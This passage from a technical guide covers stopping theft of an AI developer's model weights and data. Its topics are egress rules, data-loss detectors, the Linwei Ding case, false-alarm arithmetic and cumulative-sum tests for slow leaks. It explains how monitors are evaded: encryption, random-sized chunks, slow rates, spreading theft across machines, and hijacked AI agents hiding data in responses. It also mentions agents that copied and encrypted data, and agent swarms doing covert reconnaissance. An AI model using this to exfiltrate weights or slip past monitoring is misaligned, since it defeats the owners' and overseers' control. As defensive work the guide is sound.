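| Cluster to customers, for responses | Every server can send data straight to the internet | Only a gateway can send data out, and only in reply to a customer's request | Data hidden in responses |
| Cluster to software sites, for updates | Any internet address | Closed; the cluster reads updates from a store with no internet access | Nothing, unless someone later connects the store to the internet |
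| Bucket to cloud storage, for backups | Any account at the storage service | A private endpoint that accepts only the company's backup account | Anything that someone with access to the backup account can copy |

Before the changes, an intruder on the cluster could have used the update route to send the weights to a rented server in about 19 minutes, at one gigabit per second. That connection now fails, and the backup route no longer leads to an outsider's account. Staff have a little more work because they must check each update and copy it into the store. The company must also restrict name lookups, which nobody listed because no program was supposed to send data that way.

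The customer route has to stay open. Closing the other two lets the company focus its content rules and upload limits on the customer gateway.

### Signs of a bad inventory

The quickest check is to compare the list with the storage bill. If the listed copies add up to 700 gigabytes and the company is paying for 3.5 terabytes, the list is missing something, and forgotten checkpoints are a likely cause. They are easy to forget because nothing breaks when they are ignored. Other warning signs are an owner who has left the company, a laptop that hasn't connected for months and no entries for partners that run the model.

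A flow that appears in the logs but not on the list of flows needs an explanation. A listed flow that has carried no traffic for six months is probably a route the company can close. A destination recorded as "any" means that nobody has worked out what the program needs.

Exceptions that never expire do the most damage, because approved routes stay open after the need for them ends. An engineer might open a route to an outside storage service for a weekend's data transfer, then change jobs, and the route would still be there two years later. Large developers have this problem too. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its remaining work, at a time when 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Every exception should have an owner and an end date, and the firewall should remove it on that date unless the owner requests it again.

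## Inspecting outgoing content for models and data

Almost all the traffic that leaves by the remaining open routes is harmless. Data-loss monitoring looks for the exceptions by reading outgoing content and comparing it with what the company wants to protect. Some methods recognise only exact copies of known files, while others can recognise material that nobody has listed.

### Recognising files and pieces of files

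Most file formats begin with a recognisable sequence of bytes, so a monitoring tool can identify a file's type even if someone has renamed it. Files in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, start with those four letters. A file in safetensors, a common format for sharing weights, starts with the length of its header, which lists the name, dimensions and number format of every table of weights. Checkpoints saved by PyTorch, a widely used training framework, are normally ZIP archives, so the tool has to look inside to tell them from other ZIP archives.

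Reading a few hundred bytes takes very little computation, so a company can check the file type of every transfer. The check will catch an engineer copying a checkpoint to personal storage, or a thief who takes no precautions. It misses weights inside an encrypted file or an archive the tool can't open. It also doesn't distinguish secret models from public ones, which causes false alarms because engineers at an AI company transfer public models constantly. Comparing the file's header with those of the company's own models removes many of these false alarms. But if the company built its model on a public one, the two headers may be identical.

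A hash is a short number computed from the entire contents of a file. A SHA-256 hash, a common kind, is 32 bytes long, and two different files practically never have the same one. The company computes a hash for each artifact in its inventory, and the tool hashes each outgoing file and looks for a match. A match is close to proof that this exact file is leaving, so the only false alarms come from legitimate transfers such as backups. But changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, so the method misses any file that someone has edited, converted or split, and every new checkpoint needs its own entry. Large files are also slow to check. At one gigabyte a second, hashing two terabytes takes 33 minutes, and the tool can't check for a match until it has read the last byte. On a network, it must either hold the file back until then or raise the alarm after the file has gone.

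Fingerprinting applies the same idea to fragments. For a document, the tool computes a hash for every run of, say, eight consecutive words and stores a sample of the hashes. A 2,000-word design document contains 1,993 such runs, and keeping one in ten leaves about 200 fingerprints. A 150-word passage pasted from it into an email contains 143 of those runs, and about 14 should match stored fingerprints. For weights, the tool can fingerprint blocks of bytes instead. Two terabytes split into 1-megabyte blocks need two million fingerprints, which take up only 64 megabytes.

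Fingerprints can catch a copied paragraph or part of a weights file that a hash of the whole file would miss. They fail when the wording or the bytes change throughout, as in a translation or weights converted to a different number format. They take more computation than whole-file hashes because the tool has to extract the text from every kind of document and search a large index. Standard contract clauses and open-source code cause false alarms unless someone removes common passages from the index.

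### Patterns for keys and personal data

Pattern rules describe the format of sensitive data, so they work without a copy of the specific item. Many services issue access keys with a fixed prefix and length, and a private key file usually has a standard first line. A credit card number ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a rule can discard nine in ten random numbers of the right length. These rules take little computation and are good at catching a password file or a customer list.

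Detectors work much less well when the data has no fixed form. A raw 256-bit key is just random bytes, recognisable only by comparison with a stored hash of the real key. Detection of personal data is also uneven. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) tested four commercial and open-source detectors on 1,773 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which people had already checked by hand. Microsoft's open-source Presidio found 97% of the documents containing a US Social Security number, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure detector 70%. All four were unable to detect the same seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive data in the study. Scans are harder to read than typed text, so the same tools would probably do better on email. Even so, a company that buys a detector should test it on its own documents, because a product that misses 30%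 of the documents containing something as regular as a Social Security number may do worse on an internal project name.

### Planted markers

A company can also plant records that no legitimate process uses, such as an invented customer in a database or a made-up sentence in a training set. If one appears in outgoing traffic, someone is probably copying the data around it. Planted credentials are one of the few content methods that still work after the data has left. They can raise an alarm when somebody tries to use them, even if the thief encrypted the transfer and no sensor read it.

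The chance of catching a thief rises with the number of records the thief copies. If one record in a thousand is a marker, a thief who copies 5,000 records at random has a 99.3% chance of taking at least one. A thief who copies ten, as OpenAI's agents did from one Hugging Face dataset, has a 1% chance. Markers are easy to create, but the company has to keep the list of them secret and keep them out of its own results. Thieves who recognise a marker can leave it out. A backup of the whole database copies every marker, so the alarm has to allow for backups.

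### Classifiers that judge meaning

A trained classifier has learned from examples to tell sensitive material from harmless material, so it can flag a newly written research plan that matches no hash, fingerprint or pattern. Some newer products instead use a language model, and the company describes in ordinary English what it wants to protect.

In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) evaluated a system of this kind that checks what employees type into AI coding agents before the text leaves the company. They generated 2,000 artificial prompts, mostly in English and Korean. They used some to develop a 106-line policy and kept 927, built from templates not used in development, for a single final test. The system stopped 355 of the 368 prompts it should have stopped (96.5%) and wrongly stopped 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0%). Half of the decisions took less than 669 milliseconds, and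 one in twenty took longer than 2.4 seconds.

The system missed confidential business data that wasn't labeled as confidential, and prompts that mentioned a credential without giving its value. Seven of the 17 false alarms were questions about replacing old access keys, which the company should want its engineers to ask. The results also depended heavily on the model. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B stopped only 64.1% of the prompts it should have and wrongly stopped 14.7% of the harmless ones.

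The split between development and test prompts makes this a careful evaluation of how well the system handles accidental leaks, but it provides much less evidence about theft. Of the 982 prompts in the full set that the system was supposed to stop, 272 were attempts to manipulate the classifier rather than disclosures of sensitive data, so the headline figure only partly measures how well the system stops leaks. Park and colleagues also did not test the system against a determined attacker. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), a paper on hidden markers in documents, warns that rewording can easily defeat rule-based filters and that models that judge meaning produce more false alarms.

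Classifiers also require the most computation of any method. At 669 milliseconds per transfer, checking ten million transfers a day would take about 77 copies of the classifier running around the clock.

### Where the inspection happens

Software on the device can read a file before any program encrypts it, and can record which program opened it. It can also monitor removable drives, which a network sensor can't. But the company has to install and maintain it on every machine, and an intruder with full control of a machine may be able to switch it off. It doesn't cover personal phones and laptops. On inference servers it competes with the model for processing time, so owners may be tempted to leave it out of the zone that holds the weights.

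A decrypting proxy is a server between the company's machines and the internet. The company installs its own certificate (a digital credential used to verify a server's identity) on each machine, which then accepts the proxy in place of the real website. The proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again before passing it on. One proxy can cover thousands of machines, including those that can't run inspection software. However, it adds delay and requires extra hardware. It also breaks some applications that accept only the real site's certificate, so these need an exemption. The proxy handles employees' passwords in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

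Cloud storage services can scan files in a company's own accounts and report which ones outsiders can open. These scans can find a misplaced checkpoint or a folder shared by mistake, even if the files never crossed the office network, but they can't inspect a thief's account. Scanning can also create a new route for data to leave. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), which presents a rival system that runs on the owner's hardware, points out that a company using an outside cloud service for inspection must upload the documents it is trying to protect.

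*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company whose gateway inspects certain prompts inside the company's network before sending them to an outside model provider. Depending on the task, the gateway blocks the request, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the reply. Masking is simple but can ruin the answer, since a model can't apply an age limit if the date of birth is hidden. The company uses the gateway to reduce exposure and doesn't claim that it catches all sensitive data.

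### What encryption leaves for a sensor to see

Encryption turns a file into bytes that look random. The opening bytes that identify the file's format disappear, the hash changes, and no words or patterns remain for a rule to match. Re-encoding, which writes the same data in a different form, has a similar effect on any tool that can't reverse it. A network sensor without the key can record only the transfer's size, timing and destination.

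A decrypting proxy can remove the encryption that protects the connection, but it can't decrypt a file that the thief encrypted before sending, as the Hugging Face agents did with their archive of hacking exercises. Monitoring on the device is then the best chance of catching the theft.

Unreadable content can be a useful signal, but compressed files and video look random much as encrypted data does, and staff send encrypted documents to lawyers and banks every day. As with default-deny rules, blocking everything the tool can't read is practical for servers that hold model weights but not for an office.

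Traffic that the tool can read may still look legitimate. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) considers a hijacked AI agent that sends data through an encrypted service it is allowed to use. According to the paper, data-loss tools work well when content or a broken rule reveals the leak at a single machine or network boundary. With a hijacked agent, the defender instead has to determine whether the agent's task gave it any reason to read the file or open the connection. Data hidden in a model's responses is even harder to find, and detecting it requires checking how the model produced the text.

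### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented failure of data-loss monitoring at an AI developer involved an employee with authorised access, not malware. Linwei Ding, whom US prosecutors charged in 2024, joined Google in 2019 as an engineer working on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, and his job let him read confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such material to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, twice the figure in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). The trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine.

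Google's data-loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers, and automated tools and human analysts regularly checked its security records. Ding copied the contents of source files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the charges, alleges that this evaded the system.

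The court documents don't show which check failed, but the methods above suggest some likely reasons. A new PDF has a different hash from the original document. The uploads went to Google's own cloud service, where an upload by a Google employee would not look strange. Fingerprints of the text might have matched, but only if Google had stored them and its tools could read the PDFs. An alarm based on size would have been unlikely to go off, because the evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, which would take up about 6 megabytes as plain text, and the uploads were spread over eleven months.

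Google did detect a later upload, on December 2, 2023, when Ding sent more files to a second personal account while in China. He told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted all copies. He didn't mention the earlier files. On December 14 he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned.

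Google found the earlier uploads because of Ding's activity outside the network. On about December 29, it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It suspended his access, searched his network activity history and found the uploads, more than 19 months after the first one. Investigators also reviewed the building's security footage and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, which had made it look as if he was in the building.

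The logs therefore contained the evidence, and Google had good reason to search them on December 8, three weeks before it did. An investigator who finds one unexplained upload should check the person's whole history before accepting an explanation. The last of the earlier uploads was almost eight months old by the time of the search, so a company that kept logs for only 90 days, a common limit, would have found none of them.

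In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions and upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Espionage required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria found only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

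On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

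Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This should worry defenders more than a skillful theft would, because it still went unnoticed for more than a year and a half even though the company was logging the uploads.

### Why most alarms are false

Companies could catch more thefts by making their tools more sensitive, but thefts are so rare that even a very accurate tool produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that ten million transfers leave a company each day and ten of them are thefts. A detector catches 90% of thefts and has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, meaning that it flags one harmless transfer in 10,000. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

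9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 analysts working eight-hour days to find nine of the ten thefts. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million.

In the evaluation by Park and colleagues, 95% of the prompts that the system stopped were ones it should have stopped, because 40% of the test prompts belonged in that group. With the same error rates on the ten million transfers, it would raise about 300,000 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in about 31,000 would be real. Its designers built it to warn employees about their own prompts, where false alarms matter less because each one wastes only a few seconds. A buyer can estimate how many false alarms to expect by asking the vendor for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and multiplying it by the number of transfers the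 company makes.

Sensitive content is also much more common than theft, so a detector that correctly recognises all sensitive content will mostly flag people doing their jobs. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse* cites figures from Cyberhaven Labs, covering seven million workers, in which 34.8% of the data people submitted to AI tools was sensitive.

A second signal can greatly reduce the false alarms. Suppose the company also checks whether the machine has sent data to that destination before, and that the destination is new in 80% of thefts but only 1% of harmless transfers. The table shows the results under different rules.

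| When the alarm sounds | Thefts caught, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious content | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Suspicious content and a new destination, unrelated errors | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |
| Suspicious content and a new destination, related errors | 7.2 | 300 | 2.3% |
| Either one | 9.8 | 101,000 | 0.01% |

Requiring both signals removes 99% of the false alarms if the two checks' false alarms are independent, but in practice they often aren't. When an engineer sets up a new backup of a model, the content looks like weights and the destination is new, so both checks flag the same harmless transfer. The third row assumes that this happens with 30% of the content detector's false alarms, which eliminates most of the improvement. The best signals to combine are therefore ones that harmless events rarely trigger together, such as suspicious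 content and a file read by an account that has never opened that file before.

Requiring both signals also means missing some thefts. A company can catch some of them by scoring each signal and investigating the highest totals, so that an exact match with the hash of an unreleased model is enough to prompt an investigation but a new destination alone is not. It can also add up evidence over days or weeks, which helps when a thief sends many small transfers.

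Another remedy is to apply the rule to fewer transfers, which is one more practical reason for separate zones. If the zone that holds the weights makes 10,000 transfers a day, the same 0.01% rate produces one false alarm a day, which one person can investigate properly.

Many security teams handle false alarms by adding exceptions to their detection rules, which can outlive their purpose, as firewall exceptions do. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) traces how these exceptions accumulate in shared collections of rules. One rule ignored everything in the Windows "Program Files" folder, where most applications are installed. According to a comment, users were supposed to replace the folder with the specific applications they had, but the exception stayed unchanged for three and a half years, and everyone who downloaded the rule got it too. An exception for a backup job should name the program,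 the account and the destination, so that it doesn't also cover a thief using the same folder.

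## Detecting small transfers that add up to a theft

An alarm that checks each upload separately misses a theft split into uploads that are each below its threshold. To catch it, a defender has to add up evidence over days or weeks and judge the total.

Intruders control both the size of the pieces of stolen data and how fast they send them. MITRE lists the group LuminousMoth, which split archives to get around a 5-megabyte limit. Intruders in another campaign lowered the bandwidth setting in Rclone, a legitimate file-copying program. StealBit, a tool for stealing files, also has a transfer-rate setting.

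MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* (2025) recommends looking for uploads of nearly equal size at regular intervals, especially from programs that don't normally use the network. The defender sets how much the sizes may vary, for example 5% either way. This would catch a thief who splits a file into equal pieces. But LunarWeb, another piece of malware on MITRE's list, splits large files into pieces of random size between 384 and 512 kilobytes, which is about 14% either side of the midpoint. Varying the sizes this way has no drawback for the thief.

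### What to add up

A defender can keep running totals for each machine, account, destination and artifact. Each total catches a different kind of theft.

| Total kept for each | Theft it can reveal | How a thief can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | One server sending out pieces for weeks | Use many machines |
| Account | One stolen credential used from many machines | Use many accounts |
| Destination | Many machines sending to one outside server | Use many servers, or a service the company already uses |
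| Artifact | Repeated partial reads of one file, by anyone | Copy the weights from a server's memory |

The artifact total needs file-access logs, but it is the best of the four for detecting theft of small files. Suppose an inference server reads a 200-megabyte adapter once a day, when it restarts. Over 30 days, the logged reads should total 6 gigabytes. If they total 6.2, somebody has read the equivalent of one more copy, even if they did it a megabyte at a time. The same 200 megabytes would be very hard to find in the server's network traffic, which varies by that much from day to day.

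The destination total is useful because malware repeatedly contacts the same server. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) analysed 17,577 encrypted connections from 62 recordings of infections with Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that intruders often use to run command channels. Command traffic made up 55.1% of the connections. Grouping the connections by machine, destination and port produced 2,132 groups, of which only 4.2% were command traffic. Malicious groups therefore had an average of about 108 connections each, and harmless groups about four. The recordings contain no ordinary office traffic, so the difference would probably be smaller on a working network.

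### Features of the traffic

Total bytes transferred is the traffic feature a thief has the least control over. Keeping totals for the past hour, day and month helps because a sudden burst stands out in the hourly total, while a slow leak stands out only in the monthly one.

*Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* (Alageel and Maffeis, 2025) reports that malware used for long-term espionage tends at first to receive more than it sends, because it is downloading instructions and further programs. Uploads dominate only once the theft begins. Defenders should therefore look for a change in either direction in a machine's usual ratio of uploads to downloads.

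A defender can measure how regularly a machine contacts a destination by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between connections by their average. A program that checks in every 300 seconds, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, scores 0.05. A person who opens ten pages in a minute and then none for an hour scores well above 1. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Cobalt Strike's users can set the interval between check-ins and add random variation to it. Variation of up to 20% either way raises the score only to about 0.12, which is still very regular. Harmless update programs are just as regular, though, so this measure needs to be combined with other features.

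Rarity measures how few of the company's machines have contacted a destination, say in the past 90 days. Espionage groups infect as few machines as they can, so few machines contact their servers. This feature fails when the intruder uses a popular service, as SesameOp showed.

For name lookups, the useful features are the name's length and its randomness, which analysts usually measure as entropy. Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the different characters in a name, where p is the fraction of the name that each character makes up. The name "mail" has four different letters, so its entropy is 2 bits per character, while a string of 32 different characters has 5 bits per character. Some harmless services also use long, random-looking names, so a single odd lookup is weak evidence. Adding up how much data a machine's lookups to one domain could carry is more reliable. *Information-Based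 Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) describes a method of this kind that can run on a company's own DNS gateway, with an allowlist to reduce false alarms.

Alageel and Maffeis define 102 features in all, because none of them separates espionage malware from ordinary browsing on its own.

### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, turns a series of slightly high readings into an alarm. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control, where a machine that has slipped slightly out of adjustment poses the same problem as a slow theft. Each day, the defender updates a running score S:

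S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

S starts at zero. z(t) is the number of standard deviations by which day t's upload exceeds the normal average, and is negative on a quiet day. Subtracting the allowance k every day makes S drift downwards while uploads are normal. The "max" keeps S from going below zero. Without it, a quiet month would leave S so low that a later theft could go on for weeks before S climbed back to zero.

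Suppose a server normally uploads 2 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a thief adds 0.1 gigabytes a day. The thief's share is half a standard deviation. The defender sets k = 0.25 and h = 8. The first six days of the theft might look like this:

| Day | Upload | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.14 GB | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.98 GB | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 GB | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.26 GB | 1.3 | 1.05 |
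| 5 | 2.16 GB | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 2.20 GB | 1.0 | 2.35 |

On average, the test raises an alarm after about 29 days, by which time the thief has taken 2.9 gigabytes. When there is no theft, it raises a false alarm about once every 740 days.

A simpler alarm that goes off when a day's uploads reach 2.6 gigabytes, three standard deviations above average, also gives one false alarm in about 740 days. During the theft, it has a 0.6% chance of going off each day, so on average the thief takes 16 gigabytes over 161 days before it goes off.

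The averages for the cumulative-sum test come from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives as

average days to an alarm ≈ (exp(2ab) − 2ab − 1) ÷ 2a².

Here b is h + 1.166, and a is k minus the thief's daily addition in standard deviations. The formula gives 738 days without a theft, when a is 0.25, and 29 days with the theft, when a is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The best k is half the shift the defender wants to detect. Bourazas explains that the cumulative-sum test with that setting detects the shift sooner, on average, than any other test with the same interval between false alarms.

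A defender doesn't know in advance how fast a thief will work. The next table keeps the same settings and changes the speed.

| Thief adds each day | Average days to an alarm | Taken by then | Time to take a 200 MB adapter | Time to take a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MB | 264 | 5.3 GB | 10 days | 137 years |
| 100 MB | 29 | 2.9 GB | 2 days | 27 years |
| 400 MB | 5 | 2.0 GB | half a day | 7 years |

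At all three speeds, the thief takes an average of between 2 and 5.3 gigabytes before the alarm goes off. That is at most about half a percent of a 1-terabyte model but at least ten times the size of a 200-megabyte adapter, so the test is early enough to protect the model but far too late to protect the adapter. A thief who wanted the whole model within 90 days would have to send 11 gigabytes a day, which any daily alarm would catch.

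Testing only part of the server's traffic can make theft of the adapter easier to detect. Suppose nearly all of the server's 2 gigabytes are responses that go through the customer gateway, and its other uploads have a standard deviation of only 0.01 gigabytes a day. If the thief avoids the gateway, the extra 0.1 gigabytes is ten standard deviations, and a test on those other uploads raises an alarm on the first day.

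One false alarm every 740 days is very few for a single server, but 1,000 servers would produce more than one a day. Because thefts are so rare, almost all alarms would be false. Raising h to 12 cuts the false alarms from all 1,000 servers to about one every six days, but it also raises the average time to detect a theft from 29 days to 45.

When the test alarms, it also gives a rough start date for the theft, which is the day after S was last at zero. In an example from Bourazas, the average rises at the eleventh reading, and the test alarms at the thirteenth and puts the start at the eighth. An investigator who searched the logs from the eighth reading would check three readings from before the rise but miss none after it.

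The three-deviation alarm is still worth keeping. It is a cumulative-sum test with k = 3 and h = 0, which works best for a jump of six standard deviations, such as the theft of 1.2 gigabytes in a day. The two alarms often run together. The same arithmetic works on measures other than byte counts, including suspicion scores for a model's responses.

### What the calculation assumes

The figures of 29 and 740 days hold only if the server's daily uploads are independent of each other, follow a normal distribution and keep the same average and standard deviation. Real traffic usually breaks all of these conditions to some extent.

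If a busy Monday makes a busy Tuesday more likely, the days are not independent, and a test that assumes they are can raise more false alarms than intended. In an example from Bourazas, a test set to raise one false alarm in 200 readings raises one in 38 when half of each day's deviation carries over to the next. The usual remedy is to forecast each day's traffic from the days before and run the test on the forecast errors, which are closer to independent.

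Network traffic has many more extreme values than a normal distribution. In *CESNET-TimeSeries26*, Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026) published 995 days of traffic measurements from the network that connects Czech universities and public institutions, which about half a million people use every day. They also followed one small part of the network for about four and a half years and found that a few large transfers could dominate a week's byte total. A single large backup might therefore push S past h. A defender can limit this by capping z at, say, 3, so that one day adds at most 2.75 to S, and relying on the three-deviation alarm to flag very large days.

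Counting connections as well as bytes may help. In that part of the Czech network, a forecast that took the time of year into account reduced the error for connection counts from 60.7% to 53.2%, but made no difference for bytes. A thief who sends 100 megabytes a day in 1-megabyte pieces may add 100 connections a day to a server that may otherwise make very few.

The variability can change too. If a server's uploads become twice as variable while the average stays the same, a test that should give one false alarm in 200 readings gives one in about 15.

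### Choosing a baseline and keeping it current

The defender calculates the normal average and standard deviation from a baseline period. In the example, an average calculated from 25 days will typically be wrong by about 0.04 gigabytes. If it is too low by that amount, the test raises a false alarm every 117 days instead of every 740. With 100 days, the typical error is half as large, and the test would raise a false alarm every 264 days if the average were too low by that smaller amount. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which applies the test to the ratio of two quantities, also recommends at least 100 baseline samples when the false-alarm rate must be reliable. A defender who monitors a daily upload-to-download ratio would therefore need more than three months of data.

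Even 100 days may not be enough if traffic varies by season. The yearly cycle was stronger than the weekly one for 96.8% of the institutions that Koumar and colleagues examined. A detector trained on less than a year of their data would raise an alarm every Christmas unless someone added an exception. Universities are unusually seasonal, and about a third of the institutions were at least as busy in the summer recess as in term. An AI company's traffic probably depends more on product launches and new customers, which don't recur on the same dates each year. Each server or group of similar servers needs its own baseline.

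Baselines also go out of date. Total traffic on the Czech network grew by about 5.1% a year. On a server that uploads 2 gigabytes a day, that growth would add about 0.1 gigabytes to daily uploads within a year, as much as the thief in the example, and the test can't distinguish the two. Koumar and colleagues trained a forecasting model once, and its typical error rose from 25.5% to 123.9% over 20 months without retraining. A copy retrained every 30 days stayed near 29.5%. They conclude that such a model needs retraining every two to three months.

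Frequent retraining can hide a theft. If the defender recalculates the average every 30 days from the previous 30, a theft that survives the first month becomes part of the normal level, and the test has no excess left to accumulate. A thief who increases the amount a little each month could stay hidden for much longer. It is safer to keep the old baseline running alongside the new one, and to require an explanation, such as a new customer, before accepting a higher average.

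### A theft that began before the baseline

The intruder may already be stealing when the defender starts measuring the baseline. In Mandiant's espionage cases, intruders stayed a median of 122 days, which is longer than a 100-day baseline. In the example, theft throughout the baseline would raise its average from 2 gigabytes to 2.1, so z would average zero and the test would raise alarms no more often than if there were no theft.

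*Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) points out that most detectors that learn normal traffic are designed on the assumption that their training data contains no attacks. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues, 2024) tested six detectors on several public datasets, adding attacks until they made up 12% of the training data. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are real. On an old dataset that is easy to classify, one detector's score fell from 93.8% to 40.7%. On a newer and harder one, the best of the six scored 61.7% after clean training and 24.8% after contaminated training. The attacks in these datasets include floods of traffic and password guessing, so the results show how sensitive the detectors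 are to contamination but not how well they would find a slow theft.

One response is to remove suspicious records before training, which is the aim of *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026). This should work better against occasional attacks than steady ones. In the example, every day of the baseline includes 0.1 gigabytes of stolen data, so no day stands out as one to remove.

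A better check is to calculate the expected upload from the number of tokens sent to customers instead of from past traffic. At four bytes per token, 2 gigabytes is about 500 million tokens. If the customer gateway recorded passing on 500 million tokens and the server sent out 2.1 gigabytes, the extra 0.1 gigabytes needs an explanation, even if it has been there for a long time. The defender has to allow for the bytes that encryption and addressing add, and should take the token count from the gateway because an intruder who controls the server could change its logs.

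A defender can also run the test in reverse to look for a lasting drop in uploads. If uploads fall by 0.1 gigabytes a day and nobody has switched anything off, a theft may have just ended. Running the test in both directions doubles the number of false alarms, to about one a year for each server in the example.

### Thieves who use many machines or accounts

A thief with access to 20 such servers could take 5 megabytes a day from each instead of 100 from one. That is a fortieth of a standard deviation on each server, which no test could find in a reasonable time. Adding up the uploads from all 20 doesn't help much, because if they vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of about 900 megabytes a day, and the thief adds only 100. But if all 20 send to the same outside server, the total sent to that server rises from zero to 100 megabytes on the first day.

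Combining the servers' traffic helps much more when the thief takes more data. Taking 0.1 gigabytes a day from each of the 20 servers adds up to 2 gigabytes, which is 2.2 standard deviations of the combined traffic. The test on the total raises an alarm after about five days, compared with an average of 29 days for a test on any one server. This again depends on the servers varying independently. Servers in a cluster that serves the same customers are all busy at the same time, so the standard deviation of their combined uploads could be as high as 4 gigabytes. The thief's 2 gigabytes would then be only half a standard deviation, and the test would again take an average of 29 days to raise an alarm. Subtracting the expected response traffic from each server's uploads before adding them up removes most of this shared variation.

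The same reasoning applies to theft split across accounts. If a thief uses ten stolen credentials to read a tenth of a file each, each account's activity looks harmless, but the total read from that file across all accounts equals one complete copy.

*SwarmReconGuard* (2026) tested running totals against similar activity, though for reconnaissance rather than theft. Groups of AI agents jointly gathered information about a system while each agent's own activity looked harmless. A cumulative-sum detector caught 75% of 80 attacks that used known strategies but only 20.5% of 200 attacks that used previously unseen ones, with false alarms in 1.25% of harmless cases. Accumulating evidence helped only with the unseen strategies, since a detector that didn't do so caught all 80 of the known-strategy attacks but just 3% of the others.

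### How detectors do on unfamiliar traffic

Detectors have their best results against slow theft through DNS lookups. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) describes a detector that can add up several hours of lookups, enough to notice ten credit card numbers leaving over six hours. In six days of traffic that peaked at 47 million lookups an hour, it wrongly flagged only 18 domains, or three a day, which one analyst can check.

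Since then, many programs have begun encrypting their lookups, which hides the names from network sensors. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested detectors by sending out an image file through encrypted lookups in six ways. The two best-known machine-learning methods in the test, random forests and gradient boosting, each found all 37 connections in a deliberately slow transfer and 253 of the 255 in the stealthiest one. Logistic regression, a simpler method, found none of the 37 and 18 of the 255. These figures don't include false alarms, and the researchers generated the transfers with their own toolkit.

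Encrypted command channels are harder to detect. Parssegny and colleagues detected Cobalt Strike from the size, direction and timing of its traffic, with average F1 scores between 0.78 and 1. Cobalt Strike can imitate the traffic of well-known websites, and they trained a separate model for each of four imitations, so a defender would need to know which sites intruders are likely to imitate. The results provide little evidence of how well the method would work on other imitations.

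Nguyen-Huu and colleagues used a stricter test, in which all of the connections from one recording went into either the training data or the test data. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.878, compared with 0.711 for labeling every connection malicious, a baseline that scored so high because more than half of the connections were malicious. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of harmless connections, the model with the best F1 score detected no command traffic at all, and another detected 13.2%. They also found that including the test data in one preparatory step inflated one model's F1 score by 0.28, about ten times the largest real improvement they measured.

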